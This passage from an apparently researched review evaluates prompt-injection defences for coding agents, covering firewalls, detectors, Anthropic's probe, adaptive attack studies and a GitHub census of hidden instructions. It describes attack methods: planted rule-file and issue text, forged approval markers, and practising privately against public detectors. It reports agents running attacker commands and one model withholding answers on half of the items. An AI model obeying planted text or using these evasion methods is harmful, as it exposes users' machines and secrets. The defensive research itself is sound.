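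The second sanitizer is the tool-output firewall from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). A general-purpose language model with no special training receives the user's task and each tool output, then writes a cleaned version of the output for the agent. With GPT-4o, fixed attacks had a 0% success rate on both AgentDojo and τ-bench. The paper's abstract claims perfect security on four benchmarks, but its results include a 16% attack success rate on one of them, Agent Security Bench.

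The researchers blame that benchmark for the 16%, with some justification. It counts an attack as successful whenever the agent calls one of the attacker's tools, and it adds those tools to the agent's options even when the agent did not select them. When the researchers stopped adding the tools this way, the success rate of attacks on an agent with no defence fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. With the firewall, the share of ordinary tasks completed on AgentDojo fell from 83% to 74%. The researchers examined nine tasks that had become less reliable and attributed seven of the declines to mistakes by the agent and two to text the firewall had removed.

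To find out whether the firewall was strong or the benchmarks were weak, they built a test in three stages and ran it on AgentDojo's team-chat tasks. Each stage attacked only the scenarios that had survived the one before:

| Defence | Existing fixed attacks | New attacks written in advance | Attacks revised over ten rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-output firewall | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30% |
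| PromptArmor | 8% | 64% | 3.5% | 75.5% |

In the last stage, the attacker knew the defence and received feedback on how it had responded. The attacks in the middle column did not adapt at all, yet they still succeeded in an eighth of the scenarios against the firewall and most of those against PromptArmor. The near-zero score on AgentDojo therefore came partly from how familiar its stock attacks had become.

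The 30% success rate against the firewall and the 83% against DataFilter don't show that the firewall is sturdier, because the firewall's attacker had ten rounds and DataFilter's had up to 800 queries. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. It gave its attacker six rounds and told it only whether each text had succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, success against DataFilter rose from 12.6% for AgentDojo's main fixed attack to 33.4%. The models and tasks differ, but under short attacks the two sanitizers look about equally resistant. DataFilter's developers had measured only 0.2% for the same fixed attack with GPT-4o, so even a fixed-attack score may not carry over when the agent's model changes.

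In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as the attacker by letting it query the defended system and observe the outcome. They tested it against seven defences, including PIGuard, Prompt Guard, PromptArmor and DataFilter. Most tasks involved answering questions about documents. No defence both resisted the attacker and kept the system useful. Those that resisted best also blocked a lot of harmless text.

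### The one check that held

An April 2026 test is sometimes the best argument for moving the defence out of the model altogether. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access token, into a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to make the chatbot reveal them in a reply. The attacker was the chatbot's user, so this was direct rather than indirect injection, and the chatbot ran no commands.

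Both the attacker and the target ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and revised its approach according to how much had leaked. Of the nine configurations, one had no defence, six had a single defence each, one had all six defences, and one had all but the output check. The output check was ordinary program code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt.

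Only the two configurations with the output check leaked nothing. Each went through three full campaigns, 15,000 attacks in all. The defences tested alone without the check all had a serious leak within 300 rounds. The text screen, which combined search patterns with a language-model classifier, broke first, at round 39, after about 390 messages. Simple rules in the system prompt telling the model never to reveal credentials lasted until round 49. One campaign per defence is too little to rank the two, but the screen clearly did not delay the attackers for long.

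The perfect score should be discounted somewhat, because the output check searched replies for text from the system prompt and the scoring program detected leaks in much the same way. A reply that revealed a secret in altered form could have passed the check and been scored as no leak. Layered defences also did better than the study's headline suggests. With everything except the output check in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but even the worst leak scored too low to include one complete secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

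The experiment shows an advantage of checking the result with a program that compares strings, because the attacker's persuasion worked on the model but had no effect on the program. A coding agent's shell is harder to guard this way. The program only had to look for three known secrets, whereas harmful commands have no fixed wording to search for.

### The newest models, with no filter in front

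Models themselves have become much harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a large public red-teaming contest now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The study examines whether a stronger attacker can still succeed.

The researchers built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a blood-pressure reading. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the right tool with almost exactly the right details. Harmless goals let the researchers test whether a model follows planted text without also testing whether it recognises danger. An agent asked to upload a password file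 might refuse because the upload looks harmful, so these results may overstate how often it would run an obviously malicious command. However, the researchers point out that an attacker can sometimes cause harm through a series of steps that each look routine.

The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and their best attempts. Together they had 320 tries per scenario. They received a score and the target's visible behaviour after each try, but not its private reasoning. The researchers switched off Google's safety classifiers and all the injection defences that sit outside the Gemini models. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the targets resisted in these shares of scenarios:

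| Target model | Resisted for 150 tries | Resisted for all 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is a large improvement on the other models, but attacks on it were still succeeding when testing stopped. The first 150 tries broke 13 scenarios, and the next 170 broke 21. The attacker's strength also mattered. When the three Gemini Flash models attacked, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 tries in all 100 scenarios.

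These rates measure how well the model itself resists attacks, and don't directly measure how well a text screen would protect it. Kurakin and colleagues did not test a filter in front of Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unknown whether one would stop the attacks that still succeed.

One small test had outside defences switched on. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash, as Google sells it through its cloud service, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in 6 of them within 25 tries. That is a low rate, but there was no matching run with the defences off, so it is unknown how much of the resistance came from them. The open-weight models in the table follow planted text so readily that a screen would have to provide nearly all the protection.

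### Would a real attacker get this many tries?

One could reasonably object that a search with hundreds of scored tries is weak evidence about the stranger who comments on issue 12. That person receives no score from 1 to 10, does not see the agent's reasoning or know what the developer asked for, and may never learn whether an agent read the comment. Repeated failed attempts in a public thread could also attract attention.

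Researchers who run such attacks accept part of the objection. *AutoPI* (2026) gives its attacker many tries and knowledge of the scenario. It calls these conditions "deliberately permissive" and does not treat its results as estimates of real-world risk. Nasr and colleagues write that they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. Wang and colleagues call the search that defeated DataFilter unrealistic but useful as a worst case.

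The computation and skill these attacks require are obstacles too. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that they can require hundreds of live runs per task, plus calls to other language models that write and score the texts. Even specialists with working code can fail. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to run the released PISmith code against several combinations of model and defence. In most of them the attacker never received a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly adds that a failed attack run is no evidence that a defence is robust.

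The best reply is that attackers can practise privately. ProtectAI v2, PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 are free to download, and a private copy gives exact scores for any number of texts. Anyone who subscribes to a commercial coding agent can also create a repository, plant an issue in it and watch what the agent does. When the search beat a filter guarding Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries was between 21 and 46, far below the 800-query limit.

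Practice only helps if it carries over to targets the attacker has not seen, and there is good evidence that it can. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker on 100 examples from one set of questions, then used it on twelve other sets. The target model had been trained to resist injection. Averaged over all thirteen sets, a single try succeeded 87% of the time. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, an attacker that had practised only on office tasks succeeded on 24% of single tries. Adding GitHub tasks from another benchmark to its practice raised this to 52%.

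The effect was even larger in the agent-swarm study. In one experiment, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any prepared strategies. When the attacker started afresh on each scenario, the target resisted all 150 tries in 35% of scenarios. When the attacker could keep a record of what had worked on earlier scenarios, that figure fell to 5%. The results in the table above come from attackers whose record did not change, so they may understate what a persistent attacker could do.

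Practising on a commercial agent has limits, however. The attacker learns whether an attack worked but does not see the private filter's score. The vendor can change the filter at any time and could notice an account that repeatedly triggers it. The real target may also have different tools and be working on a different user request.

The six-round attack in *AutoDojo* gives the attacker more feedback than a single blind comment but less than a search with 800 scored queries. *AutoDojo* assumes an attacker who does not know which defence is running or what the user has asked for, and who can observe only successes. The same planted text had to work across several requests. With GPT-4o-mini, success against PIGuard rose from zero for the fixed attack to 28%, and success against ProtectAI v2 rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, success against PIGuard was 4.6%. These rates are far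 below those in the 800-query search, although the attacker could still practise on the defended agent.

The same study gives a reason to expect filters to do worse in software work. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user spelled out the whole task, but 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever some outside text required. A developer's request to "fix issue 12" is closer to the second kind, because the agent has to read the issue to learn what to do.

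Low success rates are also less reassuring when an attack is easy to repeat. If a text works on 5% of agents and 1,000 agents read it, about 50 will follow it. The objection about realism is therefore a good reason not to read 90% as the chance that a given project will be compromised, but it gives little reason to trust a filter. It gives the least reason to a team that installs a public detector unchanged in front of a popular coding agent, because an attacker can reproduce that setup almost exactly. A vendor that often updates a private screen can argue more plausibly that the six-round results apply to it.

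## Whole coding agents tested with and without screening

Most of the filter tests so far used simulated offices, shops and banks. The first large test of complete coding products, *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), did not include a text screen. The researchers built AIShellJack, which plants an instruction in a project's rule file, opens the project in a code editor, asks the editor's agent to refactor the code and records every command that runs. They wrote 314 attack texts, based on a public library of commands that security teams use to check their own defences, and tried them on 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

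When Cursor chose the model itself, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the texts led it to run a matching command, depending on the project. The lowest rate, 41.1%, came from Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents had almost no protection against an attack, because the researchers switched on automatic approval and emptied Copilot's list of forbidden commands. They ran each test once.

The successful attacks also varied widely in seriousness. In Cursor, attacks that only gathered information about the system, such as listing its settings, succeeded 91.1% of the time, while attacks that sent data out succeeded 55.6% of the time. The scoring software counted a partial match as a success. Two of the researchers checked 339 runs by hand and found that the software had judged 99.1% of them correctly and that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action.

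Success depended heavily on the wording of the planted text and hardly at all on what the user asked for. In a smaller test of 20 attacks, 15 worked in their standard form. When the researchers removed most of the wording that presented the command as part of the job, at most one worked. All 314 texts shared that wording, so a phrase filter written for it would probably have scored very well here but been of little use against attacks worded differently.

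With the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, the attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, so the editor evidently made a difference too. Measuring the effect of a text screen therefore requires running the same attacks on the same product with the screen on and off, rather than comparing two products.

Attack success rates were still high in 2026. Vaughan (2026) summarises IssueTrojanBench, a July 2026 benchmark that ran 4,176 attacks on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop through malicious issues. According to this summary, 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every guardrail, and the model's own refusal was the main defence against the rest. In one category, the issue presents a disguised package as necessary for the fix. The harmful step then looks like part of the assigned work, which may be why the 66.5% rate is so much higher than most of the rates below.

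### The text screen in auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with its text screen and its command reviewer. The text screen, which Anthropic calls a prompt-injection probe, runs on Anthropic's servers and scans file contents, web pages, shell output and the responses of outside tools. It adds a warning to suspicious content but doesn't remove the content. Anthropic's two posts on auto mode don't explain how the screen identifies suspicious content, so it may or may not resemble the probes Fomin trained.

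Anthropic added the probe because withholding tool outputs from the command reviewer does not protect the agent, and a hijacked agent might propose a command that the reviewer accepts. With both checks in place, an attack has to evade the probe or hijack the agent despite the probe's warning, and then make the agent propose a command that seems to fit the user's request. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than getting past either check alone.

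The argument is reasonable, but the benefit depends on how often the two checks catch different attacks. If the probe mainly flags crude attacks whose commands the reviewer would refuse anyway, it prevents little extra harm. Neither post gives the numbers needed to measure this. The engineering post reports the command reviewer's error rates on three datasets but gives no error rates for the probe. The later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports results only for auto mode as a whole.

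### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The main result in that later post comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were current on July 17, 2026. Anthropic did not have access to the scenarios. A successful attack would have led to an irreversible action such as stealing sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for credentials, but the goals were not shell commands as such.

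The counts below are calculated from the post's percentages, assuming that each model faced all 720 tries and that the average with safeguards off covers the same three Claude models.

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 2,160 |
| The same models, safeguards off | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
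| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The zero successful attacks in auto mode are very weak evidence about the probe's effect. With every safeguard off, the Claude models resisted all but about two of 2,160 attacks, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. If auto mode made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that both successes fell in the unguarded runs. Auto mode also turns on both the probe and the command reviewer, so even a large drop would not have shown which of them caused it.

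Codex had more successful attacks to prevent. There were 137 without Auto-review, which automatically checks proposed actions, and 42 with it, a drop of about 70%. This is much better evidence that a safeguard made a difference, but Auto-review is a form of command review, not a text screen.

How far does a zero in 720 reach? If every try is independent, the true success rate for one model could be as high as 0.4% at 95% confidence:

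$$1 - 0.05^{1/720} \approx 0.4\%$$

However, ten tries at one scenario are not very independent, because they share a task, an attacker's goal and a set of tools, and tend to succeed or fail together. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one trial, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 4%. The limit also applies only to fixed attacks like these. The attacker tuned the texts against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt them to the models in the table.

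The comparison between the companies also needs care, partly because Anthropic paid for the test and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at "high". Both products used browser tools that Trajectory Labs had built, without the protections in the companies' own browser extensions, and the OpenAI model did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the post appeared. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work best on related models, which counts in Anthropic's favour unless Anthropic trained the later models to fix the weaknesses of Opus 4.7.

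### The probe with command review switched off

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, provides better evidence about the probe. It reports coding tests with and without the probe, all without the command reviewer. The security company Gray Swan supplied the attacker, an automated system called Shade. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 tries at each scenario. The card gives results for two versions of Shade, the second trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

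The percentages below are shares of all tries. The models were allowed to reason before acting. The last column counts scenarios in which at least one try succeeded.

| Model | Earlier attacker, no probe | Earlier attacker, probe | Stronger attacker, no probe | Stronger attacker, probe | Scenarios broken by stronger attacker, no probe / probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 / 36 of 40 |
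| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 / 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 / 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 / 35 of 40 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a text screen can make a coding agent follow fewer planted instructions. For Opus 5 under the stronger attacker, the probe cut successful tries by 80%, but the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios within 200 tries.

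Which of these facts matters more depends on the attacker. Suppose one planted text reaches 1,000 agents, each with the average risk for Opus 5. About 909 would follow it without the probe and about 182 with it. That is a large reduction in harm, though 182 machines would still be compromised. The probe only delays an attacker who wants one particular target and can keep trying. If every try had the same 18.21% chance of success, the first success would take about 5.5 tries on average.

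The probe also fully protected many scenarios against the earlier attacker, cutting the number broken from 27 to 11 for Opus 5 and from 31 to 18 for Fable 5.1. A screen may therefore stop some attackers altogether but only slow down a better one.

Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test and reasonably does not treat its rates as estimates of real risk, since the attacker trained on the same scenarios it then attacked. The setup may also have helped the probe, because Gray Swan did not retrain the attacker against the newest models. An attacker that had practised on the guarded agent would probably have done better.

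### Why Sonnet 5 hardly changed

The probe helped Sonnet 5 much less. Under the stronger attacker, the share of tries that succeeded fell by only about a fifth. With reasoning off, it fell from 40.30% to 37.51%, a relative drop of 7%.

Because the probe only adds a warning, a reduction in successful attacks depends on two things. Let $d$ be the share of otherwise successful attacks that the probe flags, and $h$ the share of those flagged attacks that the model abandons because of the warning. If the probe has no effect on attacks it doesn't flag, then

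$$\frac{\text{success rate with probe}}{\text{success rate without probe}} = 1 - d \times h$$

For Opus 5 under the stronger attacker, $d \times h$ is about 0.80. Neither share can exceed 1, so the probe must have flagged at least 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the model must have acted on at least 80% of those warnings. Anthropic doesn't publish the probe's catch rate, but this gives a rough lower bound. For Sonnet 5 the product is 0.19. The probe may have missed most of the attacks that fool Sonnet 5, or Sonnet 5 may have ignored most of the warnings, and the test can't show which.

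Because of another safeguard, much of the table measures Claude Opus 4.8 instead of the model named. When one of Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content blocks a request, the product can pass the request to an older model. In the coding tests with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, 99% of those sent to Fable 5, 57% of those sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5.

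Part of the explanation may be that the probe works well with Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5, turning the probe on cut the rate of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% against Mythos 5, another new model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate for Opus 5 fell from 0.56% to 0.18% in the same test, even though Anthropic did not include handovers to the older model in its coding results until September.

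Under the stronger attacker, the classifier handed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8, and nearly nine in ten of those led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the classifier chose which requests to hand over and may have left Fable 5.1 the milder-looking ones. Still, a safeguard against one danger seems to have exposed users to another. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

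The probe's effect also varies with the form of the content. In July, when Opus 4.8 used a graphical interface, the probe cut the rate of successful attacks only from 7.14% to 5.11%. In the coding test, which had almost the same starting rate, it removed about 70% of the successes. This fits the detector tests, in which a detector that did well on one kind of input could do badly on another.

### How much a zero depends on the attacker

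The same cards are a reason to be cautious about the zero from Trajectory Labs, because they show a much higher success rate with a stronger attacker. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment succeeded in none of 200 attempts without safeguards. In July, attacks on Opus 5 with the probe off succeeded in 0.56% of attempts. In September, the success rate against the same model was 2.68% with the earlier attacker and 90.93% with the stronger one.

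Part of the September rise probably comes from the handovers to Opus 4.8, but the jump from 2.68% to 90.93% happened within one card, when Gray Swan improved its attacker. By September, the text screen was preventing four out of five attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, though someone who had read only the July card could have concluded that Opus 5 hardly needed one.

Fixed collections of attacks are now almost useless for measuring a screen on these models. Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of 1,804 attacks taken from public contests. In its coding scenarios, with no injection screen, Fable 5.1 was broken within 15 tries in only 0.3% of cases, so even a perfect screen could not improve the result much. The same collection might still show a difference for an open-weight model that is broken more often.

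The September card corrects an error in earlier cards. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had let the models reason. The July figures used here come from runs that Anthropic had labelled correctly. For Sonnet 5 under the stronger attacker, switching reasoning off roughly doubled the attack success rate, from 19.47% to 40.30%. That difference is much larger than any the probe made for the same model.

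### Crediting the right layer

To measure what a text screen adds to a coding agent that already has command review, a tester would need to run the same attacks four times: with neither defence, with the screen alone, with command review alone, and with both. The difference between the last two results is what the screen adds. If it is close to zero, the vendor could drop the screen without making users less safe, even if the screen performs very well when tested alone.

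None of these tests covered all four combinations of the two defences. Trajectory Labs tested Claude with neither defence and with both. Anthropic's coding tests compared using neither defence with using the screen alone, and its browser tests compared using neither with using both. In the July browser tests, using both cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.08% on Opus 4.8 and from 29.7% to zero on Mythos 5.

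The browser and coding tests used different attacks, so subtracting one result from the other doesn't show that the probe stops about 70% of attacks and command review stops the rest. The browser attacks were texts prepared in advance on an older model, while the coding attacker had trained on its test scenarios. Given the published figures, a probe that misses a fifth of the coding attacks could still catch nearly all of the browser attacks, or command review could have provided almost all of the protection in the browser test.

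Nguyen and colleagues placed safety classifiers in front of terminal agents and changed nothing else, so their results are cleaner evidence on this point. The classifiers reduced successful attacks by about a quarter. The probe reduced them by between 19% and 80% under the stronger attacker when the models could reason. The attacks and agents differ too much to say which screen is better, but both results suggest that screening reduces successful attacks without eliminating them.

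More of this evidence ought to come from other companies. VentureBeat's comparison of four AI labs, covering documents published up to May 2026, lists Gray Swan's attacker and several other tests for Anthropic. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it lists an internal evaluation of connectors, which link a model to outside services.

Anthropic's coding results also lack a false-positive rate for the probe, so nobody outside Anthropic can judge whether the reduction in successful attacks justifies the disruption from false alarms. Users might tolerate a fairly high rate of mistaken warnings, but an agent that receives needless warnings in every long session might get no useful information from them, or might refuse useful instructions in a bug report.

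### A defence written into the prompt

SkillShield goes further than a warning by giving the model security instructions before it starts work. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn known attacks, or records of an agent's past failures, into a document of up to 10,000 characters that describes dangerous patterns and includes instructions to refuse them. The document stays in the system prompt throughout the session. SkillShield is an alternative to text screens because it serves the same purpose without examining incoming text.

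The researchers tested the defence with six models on RedCode, a collection of harmful tasks for coding agents. Without a defence, the agents carried out 67.4% of the harmful execution tasks. With a single document covering every type of threat, they carried out 43.6% when the document was based on known attacks and 40.1% when it was based on past failures. Documents written for one type of threat reduced these rates to 14.5% and 10.1% respectively, but an operator would have to know the type of attack in advance, which is realistic for a narrow service but not for a general coding agent.

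Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that screens requests, did about as well as the general document, at 42.7%. Prompt Guard 2 had no effect, at 67.6%, but it looks for attempts to manipulate a model, and these requests were plainly worded. When the researchers put the same requests in a well-known type of role-play template, it blocked 99.6% of them, so it evidently responds to how a request is framed rather than to the danger of the command.

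SkillShield's result is only weak evidence about planted text. In RedCode the harmful task is the agent's assignment, while a comment under issue 12 distracts the agent from a legitimate assignment, and a model may treat the two quite differently. Wu and colleagues make no claim about instructions that arrive in project files, and they tested no adaptive attacks. Under the role-play template, the rate for the general document based on past failures rose from 40.1% to 47.8%, while the rate for Llama Guard 3 stayed near 43%.

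GPT-oss-120B, one of the six models, also makes the average look better than it should. With that same document, it completed only 7.4% of the harmful tasks, while the other five completed 46.7% on average. It refused just 0.1% of the tasks, and nearly all of its attempts failed. The long instructions may have steered it away from harm or made it worse at finishing any task.

The test on harmless work doesn't show whether agents can still complete their tasks with the defence in place. The researchers gave the models descriptions of 731 ordinary software tasks and counted only refusals, so they would have missed a defence that broke an agent without making it refuse. The versions of the defence built from known attacks led to refusals on safety grounds about 0.14% of the time or less.

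### An attack with no instruction to find

In August 2026, security researcher Johann Rehberger got an attacker's code to run in up to 80% of his attempts against Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode (Constantin, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, 2026). Anthropic told him the behaviour was by design.

Rehberger's result first circulated as a prompt injection. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later added a reader's objection, which he agreed with, that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The agent ran the code while doing what looked like ordinary work. Even a more accurate screen would not have helped, because there was no injected instruction to detect. Anthropic's coding tests would also have missed the attack, because they measure how often a model follows an injected instruction.

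## Hidden instructions found on GitHub and reported incidents

Researchers wrote or generated nearly all the attacks in the tests so far. To find out what strangers plant, Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items.

### How the search worked

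About 95 million of the items form a full collection of the public issues and pull requests that people and programs created on GitHub from June to September 2026. The rest come from a public archive of GitHub activity that goes back to August 2025 and includes comments. The archive is incomplete, and for August 2026 it has only about 2% of the issues in the full collection.

Nakibly and Babo looked for text that GitHub does not display to a person but that an agent receives, which in issues, pull requests and comments meant HTML comments. They then narrowed the results in stages:

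| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments searched | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, apart from routine markers left by known bots | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger language model | 13,141 |
| Left after removing text from the project's own templates | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers as addressed to AI agents | 2,281 |

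Many projects put hidden guidance in the template that people fill in to open an issue, and GitHub copies that guidance into every new issue. Without the template check, the researchers would have blamed the wrong person for 60% of the items the stronger model kept.

The stronger model was poor at recognising attacks. Among the 5,251 items that people reviewed, it had labelled 1,019 as attacks, and the reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. It had put the other 11 real attacks in a milder category. The 987 rejected labels overstate the problem, because some were for items in which owners were testing their own agents, and a screen would be right to flag those. Counting all 987 as wrong gives about 31 wrong labels for every right one, even though they make up only 0.02% of the items with hidden text, far below the 1% false-positive rate at which Liu compared detectors.

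### Who was attacked

The attackers chose their targets with some care. In 24 of the 43 attacks, the attacker addressed a particular agent that the project runs, most often one that sorts new issues. In nine, the attacker named that agent's real tools or output fields, which suggests that they had read the project's configuration. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were on projects owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

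Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets such as access tokens, which was the most common goal. Eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, for example by telling it that someone had already reviewed and approved the issue. The other 16 tried to get the agent to do a side task, but 11 of them came from a single account, which filed the same issue in 11 of its own repositories, asking any agent that worked on it to endorse and follow the account.

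Security researchers may have written some of the 43. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran, and the typical account was almost three years old. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets.

Maintainers rarely remove the hidden text. On November 10, 2026, the text of 34 attacks was still online, and only one of the attacked projects had itself removed an attack. Closing an issue does not delete its text, so an agent that looks through old issues can still read it.

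### What else people hide

Attacks made up only 2% of the hidden text addressed to agents:

| Use | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent leaves a hidden claim on an issue so that other agents skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | A template tells agents not to edit the section meant for a person |
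| Attacks | 43 | A false instruction update tells an issue-sorting agent to run commands |

Coordination is also growing fastest, rising from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026. Attacks showed no clear trend over the same period.

No detector can tell a real coordination marker from a forged one by reading it, because these markers are plain text in public threads and anyone who can comment can type an identical one. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, in 10 projects, that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. A forged approval would differ from a real one only in who posted it, and this question of authority is central to Zhang and colleagues' definition. Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a project's real markers, but did not check whether the programs that read the markers verify the author.

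### Matching phrases or removing all hidden text

In the phrase search described earlier, 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms. Twelve of those came from people testing injection detectors and sanitizers. A screen that used the same phrases without the search's exclusions would probably have done worse. Attackers can also evade phrase lists. One attacker posted the same request twice and disguised the characters the second time, apparently to get past filters.

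A filter can remove every HTML comment without judging the wording. To measure the effect of doing so, Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. They gave each model the role of the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, such as an issue sorter or a code reviewer, along with simulated tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. Each model received each item once with the hidden text and once without. The researchers recorded the tool calls it requested in a single response and ran none of them.

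With the hidden text left in, the models responded to the 43 attacks as follows:

| Model | Followed all or part of the attack | Returned no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight of the attacks (19%). In four of them, it ran the attacker's commands or tried to send out information about the machine. In the other four, it only applied the labels the attacker wanted, so the rate for harmful commands alone is closer to 9%. This is still worrying, because a small, cheap model is a natural choice for an agent that reads every new issue.

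The zeros for the other models are encouraging but limited evidence. Each model could respond only once to each attack, so attacks that needed several steps could not finish, and the researchers gave the agents approximate instructions instead of the real projects' own. Some of the safety also meant that less work got done. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for about half of the items, which would have left those issues unsorted, and it still returned none for six items after the hidden text was removed.

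Once the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model followed any of the attacks. That result was almost guaranteed, because the search had looked only inside HTML comments, so removing them removed every attack in the replay. The census total is a lower bound because it leaves out instructions in visible titles or issue bodies, program code and rule files. Stripping comments would not stop attacks in those places, but it does force attackers to write where a maintainer might notice.

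GitHub strips HTML comments for its Copilot cloud agent, which would have stopped all 43 attacks. Its other rule, which withholds comments by outsiders, would have stopped none of them, because 39 were in issues and four were in pull requests, rather than in comments on them. However, the archive's coverage of such comments is thin, so the census may well have missed attacks there.

Stripping all hidden text harms projects that use it legitimately. In the census, harmless findings outnumbered attacks 52 to 1. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing text hidden by outsiders and keeping text hidden by the project's members and bots. Outsiders posted 30 of the 43 attacks, so this rule would have removed those. The other 13, including the 11 copies of the endorsement request, came from the repository owner's account and would have remained.

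The recorded author of a text may not be the person who wrote it. In one small game project, a bot files players' feature requests as issues, and a coding agent implements them. One request included a hidden instruction to add a backdoor. An author check would have returned the bot's name instead of the player's. Conversely, text from a project's templates appears under the name of whichever outsider filled in the form, so a filter would have to compare it with the templates to identify whose text it was.

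### What rare attacks do to a detector

If $p$ is the share of items that contain an attack, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then for rare attacks:

$$\text{false alarms per attack caught} \approx \frac{f}{d \times p}$$

The best detector in Liu's AgentDojo test caught 82% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. If it performed equally well on GitHub and screened everything there, it would raise about 40,000 false alarms for each attack it caught:

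$$\frac{0.01 \times 3{,}300{,}000}{0.82} \approx 40{,}000$$

No team could review that many. About one in 114,000 items with hidden text contained an attack, so screening only those items would reduce the same detector's false alarms to about 1,400 per attack caught, but it would miss all visible attacks.

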